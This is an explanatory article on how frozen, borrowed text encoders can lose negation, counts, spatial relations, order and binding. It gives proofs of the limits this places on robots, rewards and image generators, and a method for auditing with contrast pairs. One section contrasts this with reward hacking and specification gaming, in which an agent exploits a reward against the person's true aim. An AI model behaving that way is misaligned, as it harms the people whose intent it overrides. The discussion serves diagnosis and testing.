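# When an encoder cannot express what a person asked for: how to find the fault and test for it

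## How a request reaches the system that acts on it

Many AI systems receive a person's request through an *encoder*, a trained network that turns a sentence, an image or a recording into numbers. The numbers it produces for one input are that input's *embedding*. The *reader* is the scoring formula, image generator or robot policy that uses the embedding. The *conditioning interface* is the whole path from the request to the numbers the acting system depends on.

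The people who build the reader usually did not build the encoder. They take one that another group trained and keep its weights unchanged while they train the rest of the system, which makes it a *frozen* encoder. It is also *borrowed* if its makers trained it for some other purpose. This arrangement is convenient, and it works well for requests that mention different things. It is less suited to requests that mention the same things but call for different behaviour. If the encoder turns "left of" and "right of" into nearly the same numbers, a robot may put a cup on the wrong side of a plate however good its cameras and motors are. A robot may also make this mistake for reasons unrelated to the encoder.

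### One command, from words to numbers

The command "put the red cup to the left of the blue plate, and do not touch the knife" might go into the text encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021 and that developers still use in their own systems. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the encoding steps.

Software first converts the text to lower case and splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000. All the words here are common, so each probably stays whole. With the comma, that makes eighteen tokens, and start and end markers bring the total to twenty. CLIP's limit is 76, so a long paragraph of instructions would lose its end before any network processed it.

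Each token then becomes a vector, and the vectors pass through the layers of a transformer (twelve in the base model), where each one takes in information from others in the sentence. The output is a set of *token states*, one vector per token. In CLIP's transformer, a token's state can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. So the state at "cup" can reflect an earlier "red", and the state at "knife" can reflect an earlier "not", but the state at "red" cannot reflect "cup".

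Many readers need a single vector of fixed length, and reducing the token states to one vector is called *pooling*. CLIP uses the state at the end marker, which can draw on the whole sentence because it comes last. It then rescales that state and multiplies it by a learned matrix. Other encoders average the token states. The result is a *pooled vector*, which has 512 numbers in the smaller CLIP models. If the reader gets nothing else, this vector must contain the colours, the side and the prohibition on touching the knife. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, list practical reasons for using a single vector despite this limit, including fast search over billions of images.

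To compare two embeddings *u* and *v*, the usual score is their *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors' lengths do not affect it.

### What contrastive training rewards

CLIP has an image encoder as well as a text encoder, and Radford and colleagues trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. The method is *contrastive training*. For a batch of *N* pairs, the computer works out the similarity $S_{jk}$ of image *j* and text *k* in every combination. *N* of the combinations are real pairs and $N^2-N$ are wrong ones. Training then adjusts both encoders to reduce this loss:

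$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j}\left[\log\frac{e^{S_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{S_{jk}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{S_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{S_{kj}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is small when image *j* resembles its own text more than any other text in the batch. The second is small when text *j* resembles its own image more than any other image. The learned number *τ* sets how sensitive the loss is to near misses. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each image had to be matched to its own text among 32,767 wrong ones.

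If such a batch includes a photograph of a red cup to the left of a blue plate, most of the other captions will be about weddings, cars or football. A few may mention a cup, but probably none mentions a red cup and a blue plate, so those words are enough to identify the right caption and "left" adds nothing. "Left" would matter only if the batch contained a close rival, such as a second photograph with the cup on the right. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) point out that nobody designed the web-scale datasets to contain such rivals, so treating a caption as a *bag of words*, a collection without order, is a good way to reduce the loss. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that long, detailed captions make the shortcut easier because they supply more words to match on. The objective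 doesn't require a text encoder that can register word order, and the pseudocode that Radford and colleagues published allows a bag-of-words encoder in place of the transformer.

Encoders also see few examples of "not" in training, because people caption what a picture shows and rarely what is missing from it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, found negation words in only 0.70% of captions in LAION-400M, a public dataset on which several CLIP-type models were trained. At that rate, about 230 captions in a batch of 32,768 would contain one. Many of these negations don't describe the picture. In one of the paper's examples, the caption for a photograph of ribs promises that the cook will not fail.

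This argument is only about what training rewards. CLIP's transformer can represent word order, and the embedding may keep some trace of "left" or "not" even though training hardly rewarded it, so finding out whether it does requires measurement.

A language model, by contrast, trains on text alone, typically by predicting missing words or the next word. Word order helps directly with this task, since "stove" is a much better guess after "do not touch the" than after "please sit down on the". *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the image generator Imagen, notes that encoders trained on image-caption pairs may hold information especially relevant to pictures, whereas language models such as T5 have trained on far more text and far more varied text. Yuksekgonul and colleagues speculated that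 a language model's text encoder could help with composition for this reason, but that doesn't guarantee it will capture any particular distinction.

Language-model encoders also tend not to compress the text into a single vector. *i1* (2026), a recipe for training image generators, uses the final-layer state of every token, up to 256 tokens.

### Why builders borrow and freeze

The main engineering reason for freezing the weights, according to Saharia and colleagues, is that a builder can compute the embeddings of all the training captions once, in advance, so the encoder adds almost no computation to training the generator. There is a stronger reason for robots. In *RoboMP-DINOv2*, Qi and Yang (2026) train robot policies on 100 demonstrations per task, which is far too little text to teach a network English, so the language has to come from somewhere else.

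The drawback is that the builder inherits the encoder's omissions. A short proof shows that if a frozen encoder turns two requests into the same numbers, and the reader has no other information about which one the person made, no amount of training will enable the reader to tell them apart.

### Four places where an encoder carries the request

The simplest use is search. A picture search engine embeds its collection in advance, embeds the query when it arrives, and returns the pictures whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the query's. The component that reads the embeddings is a fixed formula with no learned parameters.

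The same formula can serve as a reward. In reinforcement learning an agent improves by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a number called the reward, and somebody has to say how to compute that number. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, compute it from a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling":

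$$R(s)=\cos\big(f_{\text{text}}(l),\,f_{\text{image}}(\psi(s))\big)$$

Here *l* is the sentence, *s* is the state of the simulated world and *ψ(s)* is a picture of that state. The sentence's vector needs to be computed only once, before the first attempt, so the whole training run depends on that one vector. The agent need never receive the sentence, because the request can reach it through the reward alone. *MARVL* (2026), on robot manipulation, describes the CLIP score as a common choice, which builders weight and add to an ordinary reward for finishing the task. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes the same idea for driving.

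Image generators based on diffusion start from random noise and remove it in steps, and the text embedding influences what they remove at each step. Imagen's network adds a pooled text vector to its internal signal for the current step and also uses attention to consult the whole sequence of token states. Later generators combine these inputs differently. According to Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Stable Diffusion 3 combines token states from T5 and two CLIP encoders with the pooled vectors of both CLIPs. FLUX.1 uses T5's token states and one pooled CLIP vector, and the FLUX.2 version they study takes its embeddings from the language model Qwen3. CLIP's training shapes the end marker's state directly and the other token states only indirectly, but *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP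 Embeddings* (2026) notes that Stable Diffusion attends to all of them. A test on CLIP's pooled vector may therefore reveal little about what such a generator receives.

The fourth use is in robot policies, which map what a robot senses to what it does next. In Qi and Yang's system, the instruction goes through a frozen CLIP text encoder, and a small learned network converts the resulting vector. The system joins the converted vector to the camera features and measurements of the robot's joints, and the policy generates a motion from the combined list. Larger policies, called vision-language-action models, build on a pretrained model that processes images and text together. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these, π0.5 and GR00T, which attach a separate module for generating movement. Builders often continue training the pretrained part on robot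 data, so the encoder in these models is often not frozen.

*How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) observes that in most robot policies the instruction mainly identifies the task, as in "pick up the apple". A policy trained on ten tasks needs only ten distinguishable vectors. It can therefore appear to understand language even if its conditioning interface has never had to represent a relation.

### Five distinctions that requests depend on

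The example command contains three of the five distinctions that matter here: negation, left and right, and *binding*, which means keeping track of which attribute or role belongs to which object. The other two are counting and order in time.

| Distinction | A request | The request it must stay apart from |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | do not touch the knife | do touch the knife |
| Counting | put two cups on the tray | put three cups on the tray |
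| Left and right | put the cup to the left of the plate | put the cup to the right of the plate |
| Order in time | move the cup before lifting the plate | move the cup after lifting the plate |
| Binding | put the red cup beside the blue plate | put the blue cup beside the red plate |

The two requests in the last row contain exactly the same words, so an encoder that ignores word order, such as a bag of words, cannot distinguish "the cup left of the plate" from "the plate left of the cup". In the other rows a word changes, and such an encoder could still register the change.

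Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, list exact counts, binding and explicit positions among the things real users ask image generators for. They argue that such requests are difficult because no current design represents a constraint like "exactly four objects" as a symbol, so the constraint has to emerge from a learned mapping between embeddings and pixels. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle whether the failure is at the embedding end or the pixel end.

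### Four faults behind one misplaced cup

Suppose a robot arm receives the command and puts the red cup to the right of the blue plate. At least four faults could have caused this.

The first possibility is an *encoding fault*, in which the distinction cannot be recovered from the encoder's output. "Left" and "right" have produced the same embedding, or embeddings too close for the component that reads them to separate. Kamath and colleagues hypothesize that if even a strong decoder trained for the job cannot recover a property from the embedding, a larger system is unlikely to use that property effectively.

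In a *readout fault* the distinction is in the embedding, but a fixed scoring rule cannot turn it into the right score. Suppose the arm learned its behaviour from a cosine-similarity reward. Let *u* be the embedding of the command, and let $v_L$ and $v_R$ be the embeddings of pictures with the cup on the left and on the right, all scaled to length 1. The reward favours the correct picture only if

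$$u\cdot(v_L-v_R)>0$$

The word "left" may shift *u* in a direction that a trained model could easily detect. If the two pictures do not differ along that direction, the shift does not affect the comparison, which may end in a tie or favour the wrong picture.

In a *use fault*, a learned reader receives the distinction but does not use it to decide the behaviour. Jiang and colleagues explain how this can arise in robots. Training data often pair a given scene repeatedly with one task, so the camera image alone is enough to predict the demonstrated motion. If the cup always went to the right in a particular kitchen, the policy could reproduce its demonstrations perfectly without using the instruction.

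The last is the *skill fault*, where the system cannot do what was asked even when the request is conveyed perfectly. Perhaps the arm cannot reach past the plate, even when given exact coordinates for the target, and releases the cup at the nearest free spot.

Someone watching the table sees the same misplaced cup whichever fault caused it. A correctly placed cup is not much more informative because, as Jiang and colleagues stress, successful execution cannot by itself show that a policy followed the instruction. If a system has a use fault as well as a deficient encoder, a builder who replaces the encoder may see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the old one was fine.

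### How a lost request differs from an exploited reward

AI safety researchers have long studied a related problem called *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*, in which an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward is flawed and has to be changed. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment has bugs or gaps that have to be fixed.

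A request lost in an encoder is also a failure of specification, since the system ends up with a different task from the one the person stated. The mechanism is different, though. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) supplies a useful vocabulary. A reward is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order of preference of the true objective; hacking occurs when optimisation pushes the measured reward up while making the true outcome worse. Write *r\** for what the person wants and *r̃* for the reward computed from the encoder. If the encoder has lost the side of the plate, then

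$$r^{*}(\text{left})>r^{*}(\text{right}),\qquad \tilde r(\text{left})=\tilde r(\text{right})$$

When the encoder loses a word from the request, the reward is misspecified before training starts, and there is no loophole for the agent to find. The reward favours neither side, so training may settle on whichever is easier to reach. Stopping training early or patching the simulator will not restore the lost word. The same encoder can lose the same word in picture search, where no agent is collecting reward.

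The two descriptions can overlap. A readout fault can give high scores to wrong states, and both descriptions apply if an agent optimises hard enough to find them. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) draws a similar contrast for a different signal, where training compresses several kinds of disapproval into one penalty. It suggests that refining the stated objective may not be enough in that case, and that the way the system represents the categories may have to change.

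A wrong diagnosis wastes effort because each fault requires work on a different part of the system. New demonstrations will not restore a word that a frozen encoder drops. A larger encoder will not help a policy that already receives the word but acts on the scene instead. Neither change will help if the arm is too short. Research on image-text models illustrates the risk. In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) report that most earlier researchers blamed the difficulty of combining several elements at once and designed new training methods to address it, although nobody had directly measured how much of the failure it accounted for. They describe the resulting gains as modest and inconsistent.

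## Why training cannot separate requests that arrive as the same numbers

Suppose a frozen encoder gives "put the cup to the left of the plate" and "put the cup to the right of the plate" the same embedding. If people make the two requests equally often, and the robot has no other clue about which one it received, it will fail at least half the time, even if the builder collects more demonstrations, trains for longer or switches to a larger policy.

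A *collision* occurs when two requests with different meanings get the same embedding, or embeddings too close for the reader to separate. If the embeddings are exactly equal, a few lines of algebra prove that training the reader cannot separate the requests. If they are only close, whether training can help depends on noise and on what the reader can compute.

### The proof for an exact collision

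Call the two requests *a* and *b*, and write *E* for the encoder. Let *o* stand for everything else the reader receives, such as camera images and joint positions. The policy *π* gives each possible action *x* a probability that depends on these inputs. If $E(a)=E(b)$, then for every *x* and *o*

$$\pi(x\mid E(a),o)=\pi(x\mid E(b),o)$$

because a function gives the same output for the same input. A real task takes many steps, but that doesn't change anything. If the robot starts from the same scene, its first actions have the same probabilities under both requests, so what it observes next does too, and so on to the end. Random choices inside the policy don't help, since they have no connection with the request.

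Now let *p* be the probability that the cup ends up on the left and *q* the probability that it ends up on the right. Both cannot happen, so $p+q\le 1$. With equal odds of *a* and *b*,

$$P(\text{success})=\tfrac12 p+\tfrac12 q\le\tfrac12$$

By the same steps, the success rate is at most $1/k$ when *k* equally likely requests share one embedding and need *k* incompatible outcomes. If an encoder gave the same embedding to all ten requests from "one cup" to "ten cups", the robot could succeed at most 10% of the time. If some requests are more common than others, the policy does best by always serving the most common one, and its success rate is then that request's share of the total.

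Training only selects *π*, and the inequality holds for every *π*. Training does affect how the policy fails. A policy that minimises the squared error of the cup's target position learns the average of the demonstrated targets. If half the demonstrations put the cup on each side of the plate, that average is on the plate itself. A policy that can represent several options might pick a side at random instead.

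Exact collisions do occur. Two long instructions that differ only after CLIP's length limit, for example, enter the network as the same input.

### The bound when some evidence gets through

More often the reader receives some evidence about which request the person made. Let *P* be the probability distribution of everything the reader receives under *a*, and *Q* the distribution under *b*. The *total variation distance* between them, $TV(P,Q)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

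Any reader that has to choose between the two behaviours divides its possible inputs into a set *S*, where it does what *a* requires, and the rest, where it does what *b* requires. With equal odds its success rate is

$$\tfrac12P(S)+\tfrac12\big(1-Q(S)\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(P(S)-Q(S)\big)\le\frac{1+TV(P,Q)}{2}$$

The reader can reach this limit by acting on whichever request makes the received input more likely. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) gives an equivalent result, Le Cam's lemma, in which the smallest possible sum of the two error probabilities is $1-TV$. A real system can fall well short of the limit, because the formula assumes that the reader can compute the best rule and that the robot can carry out either request.

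### When the scene supplies the missing fact

The half-and-half result assumed that only the embedding reveals the request, but sometimes the scene does too. If the table holds one red cup and one blue plate, an encoder that ignores word order is good enough for "put the red cup beside the blue plate". It might confuse this with "put the blue cup beside the red plate", but neither of those objects is on the table.

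In other cases the link between scene and request is an accident of the training data. Suppose the encoder gives "left" and "right" the same numbers, but in 90% of the training scenes for each request, a jug stood on the side opposite the one people asked for. The total variation distance between the two requests, based on the camera image alone, is then 0.8, and the robot can succeed up to 90% of the time without receiving the word. In a kitchen where the jug's position is unrelated to the request, the distance drops to 0 and the highest possible success rate drops to 50%.

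So a high success rate in scenes like these is weak evidence about the encoder, and it doesn't rule out a use fault either.

### When the reward is what loses the word

Much the same argument applies to a reward that depends on the request only through its embedding. If $E(a)=E(b)$, then $R(s,E(a))=R(s,E(b))$ in every state *s*, so any behaviour gets the same total reward under both requests. In a set-up like that of Rocamonde and colleagues, a run for "left" and a run for "right" with the same random seed would produce the same agent.

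Giving the agent the sentence through a second, better encoder would not fix this. The agent could then tell the two requests apart, but it still couldn't learn from the reward which behaviour belongs to which request. If the two requests are equally common, a policy that goes left on "left" and right on "right" gets the same reward as one that does the opposite.

### Nearly the same numbers

Exact equality is the easy case. For two embeddings of length 1, the distance between them follows from their cosine similarity:

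$$d=\sqrt{2-2\cos(u,v)}$$

Researchers have measured cosine values of 0.992 and 0.943 on real encoders. These correspond to distances of about 0.126 and 0.338 between unit-length embeddings, so the embeddings still differ even though the cosines are close to 1. Whether a component that reads the embeddings can use such a gap depends on how much they vary for other reasons, such as rounding and phrasing. For example, "put it on the left" and "it goes to the left" should lead to the same action but have different embeddings.

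In a simple model, this variation is Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* along the line between the two embeddings. The best possible success rate is then $\Phi(d/2\sigma)$, where *Φ* is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Cosine | Distance | Best success, noise 0.3 | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.992 | 0.126 | 58% | 74% | nearly 100% |
| 0.943 | 0.338 | 71% | 95% | nearly 100% |

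A cosine of 0.992 is compatible with either a serious fault or no fault, so an auditor also needs to know the size of the gap relative to the noise. Without noise, any gap would be enough in principle to tell the two requests apart. A reward that uses cosine similarity is more restricted than a learned reader, because its score for any one picture can't differ between the two requests by more than *d*.

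There is a second way for a small gap to cause trouble, which involves how sharply the reader can respond. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, proved a bound for the feed-forward blocks inside a language model, and their argument works for any reader with limited steepness. Let the inputs be *δ* apart and the correct outputs *C* apart, and suppose the reader's output can change by at most *L* per unit of input. Then the larger of its two errors is at least

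$$\frac{C-L\delta}{2}$$

Suppose the two correct positions for the cup are 40 cm apart and the embeddings are 0.126 apart. A reader with a steepness of 1 metre per unit must miss at least one of the positions by at least about 14 cm. A steepness of 3.2 is enough to get both positions right, and there is no obvious reason a network couldn't learn it. If the embeddings were only 0.001 apart, the reader would need a steepness of 400 metres per unit, and noise of 0.001 could then move the cup by 40 cm.

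Jaiswal and colleagues also looked for near-collisions in a language model with a billion parameters. They swapped single words in template sentences and measured how far the hidden states moved. For pairs such as "their" and "there", and for numbers such as 1847 and 1849, the distance stayed near zero through most layers. It grew towards the final layers, though less for numbers.

They conclude that a distinction is permanently lost once the middle layers erase it. I think their own measurements are evidence against this for these pairs.

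In a model of this kind, the state at the swapped word depends only on that word and the words before it, and the earlier words were the same in both sentences. If the two states had become exactly equal in a middle layer, they would have stayed equal in every later layer. The states diverged again, so a small difference between them must have remained.

### Whether language models produce exact collisions

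Exact collisions look very unlikely in decoder-only language models, a large family of encoders in which each token's state depends only on that token and earlier ones, as in GPT-type models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that such a model almost surely gives different prompts different final states at the last token.

For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw of weights lands in with probability 0. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that separate the prompts, with the last position attending to the first token where they differ. Finally, it shows that gradient descent can distort the space of weights but cannot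 collapse a region of it onto that probability-0 set.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, smooth components, random starting weights, step sizes between 0 and 1, and exact arithmetic. Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models and found none among about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. Their algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. However, it used the state at every position, which a system that receives only one pooled vector doesn't have.

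Builders who borrow an encoder need to check that this theorem applies before relying on it. It doesn't cover T5's encoder, where tokens also draw on later ones, or CLIP's contrastive training, and the paper leaves vision and music models as an open problem. The theorem also starts from tokens, so it doesn't cover words that the software cut off beforehand.

Computers round numbers, so two requests with slightly different exact values can arrive as the same numbers. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeating the last token of a long enough sequence can change the final state as little as you like, provided that the model's information about position fades with distance. In the paper's test of Gemma 7B, adding one more "1" to a string of around 50 ones changed the final state by little more than the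 rounding error. This matters for counting, although a request for two or three cups is much shorter. In a copying test, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states apart.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions among sampled prompts in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with 8-bit activations, the numbers passed between layers. Rounding the activations to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in deeper layers. When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits instead, they found none. A builder who compresses an encoder to save memory should therefore test the compressed version.

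These results mostly settle whether different inputs produce different numbers. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that this is almost guaranteed on a finite dataset, and proposes a more demanding test, which is whether anyone can in practice find a function that recovers the input from the numbers.

### Information that a limited reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea precise. Its example is an intercepted coded message. In Shannon's information theory, the message contains the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone without that power.

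Their definition starts with a set *V* of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Let *X* be the embedding and *Y* the fact of interest, for example whether the request contained "not". The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any rule in *V* achieves:

$$H_V(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

The *usable information* is how much the embedding reduces this uncertainty, compared with the best rule in *V* that gets no embedding:

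$$I_V(X\to Y)=H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_V(Y\mid X)$$

If *V* contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's mutual information.

A toy embedding of two numbers shows how much the choice of *V* matters. The first number is +1 for "touch" and −1 for "lift". The second is +1 for "do touch" and "do not lift", and −1 for "do not touch" and "do lift". If all four commands are equally common, no weighted sum of them predicts "not" better than chance, so a linear reader has 0 bits of usable information. A reader that multiplies the two numbers gets −1 exactly when the command contains "not", so it has the full 1 bit.

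A small trained network between a frozen encoder and a policy can help because processing an embedding, like decrypting a message, can make the information in it more usable, as *Data Checklist* (2024) also notes. Under Shannon's definition, though, processing never adds information about the request. If two requests produce exactly the same embedding and nothing else reveals which one was made, the usable information about which it was is zero for every choice of *V*.

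The amount of data also matters. Xu and colleagues proved that estimates of usable information get more accurate as the sample grows, typically with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for *N* examples, and less accurate as the model family *V* gets more complex. A large network trained on a million commands could extract a distinction that a robot policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task may not be able to.

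### How an average score hides the loss

Suppose 2% of the commands in a test are negated. A robot that ignores "not" but does everything else perfectly scores 98%. If it also drops the cup in one attempt out of ten, it scores about 88%, compared with 90% for a robot that drops the cup as often but understands "not". With 200 test commands, only about four would be negated and the standard error would be about 2 points, so the test would probably not reveal the difference.

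During training, too, if "touch" and "do not touch" have the same embedding and 98% of the commands are affirmative, the best available policy is to always touch. Even if the embeddings differ slightly, learning to use the difference can raise the average score by at most 2 points, and a builder who stops training when the average levels off may stop before the robot learns it. On a balanced test, with each command in both its affirmative and its negated form, a robot that always touches would score 50%.

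An average also gives every mistake the same weight, even though grabbing a knife after someone said not to is worse than putting a cup down in the wrong place.

### What happens when optimisation ignores something people care about

A collision removes something the person cares about from the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed this situation in general in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only *J* of them, with $J<L$. More of any attribute is always better for the person, but a shared limit on resources stops the robot from raising them all without end. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

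Their first theorem says that when a robot optimises an incomplete objective until the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. If one did not, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources on something the objective includes, and score higher.

The minimum may be tolerable, but the second theorem gives conditions under which the result is disastrous. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under those conditions, the robot eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level, whatever optimisation method it uses.

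Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the squares of their values can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. A recommender that maximises only the sum of the first two sets each of those to about 7.1 and the others to zero, for a utility of about 14.1.

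How well this carries over to an encoder depends on which words the encoder drops. "Do not touch the knife" fits the model quite well. Steering around a knife takes time, so a robot that is rewarded for speed but not for obeying the prohibition will tend to take the short path past the blade, and better optimisation makes this more likely. "Left" fits badly, because the left side of a plate isn't a resource the robot can trade for something else. "Exactly two cups" doesn't fit either, because more cups are not always better.

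Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first forbids the robot from changing anything the objective doesn't mention, which is hard to implement when nobody has a list of those things. In the second, the person watches and revises the objective at regular intervals. This works in their model if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough between revisions, and always has an objective made of the attributes that currently matter most.

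The second remedy assumes that the person can choose what the objective mentions, which may be false with a frozen encoder. If someone sees the cup on the wrong side and says "no, to the left", the correction goes through the same encoder that lost the word the first time.

### When a robot has no hypothesis that matches the person's intent

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that infer what a person wants from demonstrations or from corrective pushes on the robot's arm. The robot considers a fixed set of possible objectives, each a weighted sum of features such as the cup's distance from the table. This is a problem when the person cares about something that is not among the features.

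Their method assumes that people have consistent preferences and act on them with some noise. For a demonstrated path *x*, features $\Phi(x)$ and weights *θ*, the probability of the demonstration is

$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta)\propto e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(x)}$$

The number *β* measures how closely the person's behaviour fits the objective. Earlier methods usually fixed it in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with *θ*, so a low *β* for every *θ* indicates that none of the robot's hypotheses explains what the person did.

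In one simulated example, the robot had features for efficiency, the table and a laptop, but the demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body. The robot's belief spread out over all the possible weights, at the lowest values of *β*. In another, a person pushed the arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot's only feature was distance from the table. With a fixed *β*, the robot learned a false preference about the table and its motion began to oscillate. With an estimated *β*, it mostly disregarded the pushes but still didn't learn to keep the cup upright.

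Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mistake a missing feature for noise, especially when the robot has many hypotheses and one of them happens to fit. A collision in an encoder is an extreme case of this. The embedding of "do not touch the knife" fits "touch the knife" perfectly, so the robot cannot detect the mistake without other evidence, such as a person pulling its arm away.

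## Writing pairs of requests that differ in one thing

An auditor starts by writing *contrast pairs*, before anyone runs the encoder or the robot. Each pair consists of two requests that differ in one respect and call for different behaviour. If the system treats both requests alike, it has lost that difference at some stage. Good pairs are harder to write than they look, and several published test sets have answers that a program could guess without looking at the picture.

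### Choosing which distinctions to test

The auditor first lists the distinctions whose loss would matter in this deployment. Good sources are logs of real requests and the warnings people are likely to give the system. The auditor then ranks the distinctions by how bad it would be if the system did the opposite of what was asked, and whether anyone would notice in time to stop it. Frequency should count for less, because a rare distinction can still be the most dangerous one to lose.

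For the command about the cup, the plate and the knife, the prohibition comes first, since a cup on the wrong side is easy to move. For a robot that fills pill boxes, the difference between two tablets and three would probably come first. The two possible errors within a pair can also differ in harm. Treating "do not touch" as "touch" is dangerous, while the reverse is only unhelpful, so the auditor should count the two errors separately.

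### Pairs for the cup, the plate and the knife

There are two ways to write a pair. One changes a word, and the other keeps all the words and changes their order.

| Distinction | Pair that changes a word | Pair that only reorders words |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | do not touch the knife / do touch the knife | touch the fork, not the knife / touch the knife, not the fork |
| Counting | bring two cups / bring three cups | bring two cups and three plates / bring three cups and two plates |
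| Left and right | put the cup to the left of the plate / put the cup to the right of the plate | put the cup to the left of the plate / put the plate to the left of the cup |
| Order in time | move the cup before lifting the plate / move the cup after lifting the plate | move the cup before the plate / move the plate before the cup |
| Binding | put the red cup beside the plate / put the blue cup beside the plate | put the red cup beside the blue plate / put the blue cup beside the red plate |

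Word counts can separate the pairs in the middle column but not those in the right column. This is why *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (Garg and Shani, 2026) uses pairs such as "cat on mat" and "mat on cat".

An auditor needs both pairs that change one attribute and pairs that swap attributes between two objects, because an encoder can represent a word without representing which object it describes. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) tested 22 CLIP-type encoders on matching two pictures to two captions. When the pictures differed in one object's colour, the encoders got between 17.2% and 52.4% of the items entirely right. When two objects swapped colours, 21 of the 22 encoders got 5.8% or less.

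In each row of the table, a pair could accidentally differ in a second way. "Do touch the knife" sounds odd, and plain "touch the knife" is shorter than its negation, so a system might react to the oddness or the length. The version with the fork avoids both problems. A pair with "one cup" and "two cups" would also change a singular to a plural, so the counting pairs use two and three.

The meaning of "left" depends on whose perspective is used. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, always use the viewer's perspective, but they found no single convention in web captions. If a robot faces the person giving the command, its left is the person's right, so a robot that obeys the command could still fail the test. The request or the test instructions have to specify whose left is meant.

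For order in time, the set should include requests that mention the steps in the order they should happen and requests that mention them in reverse. A robot that ignores the word "before" and carries out steps in the order they are mentioned gets "move the cup before lifting the plate" right, but gets "before lifting the plate, move the cup" wrong.

The auditor should also write each pair at the length people use. Delisle and Perona wrote short, medium and long versions of every caption, and kept the long ones within CLIP's length limit. Most encoders scored 2 to 3 points lower on the long captions than on the short ones, although the words that mattered were the same. A system that handles "put the cup to the left of the plate" may still lose "left" in the full command about the knife.

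### Three controls

A distance between two embeddings means little without something to compare it with. Each contrast pair therefore needs a paraphrase and an unrelated request.

The paraphrase asks for the same behaviour in other words, such as "place the red cup on the left side of the blue plate". It should change the embedding only slightly, and any change it does cause is noise that a reader has to ignore. Several paraphrases are better than one. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, used nine rewording methods to create a group of variants for each caption in a pair, then checked whether the two groups separated in the embedding space.

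A paraphrase often changes more words than a contrast such as "left" versus "right" does. If an encoder mainly registers vocabulary, its output will then move further for the paraphrase than for the contrast. That is a warning sign, but a reader of that output might still be able to use the smaller movement if it always goes in the same direction.

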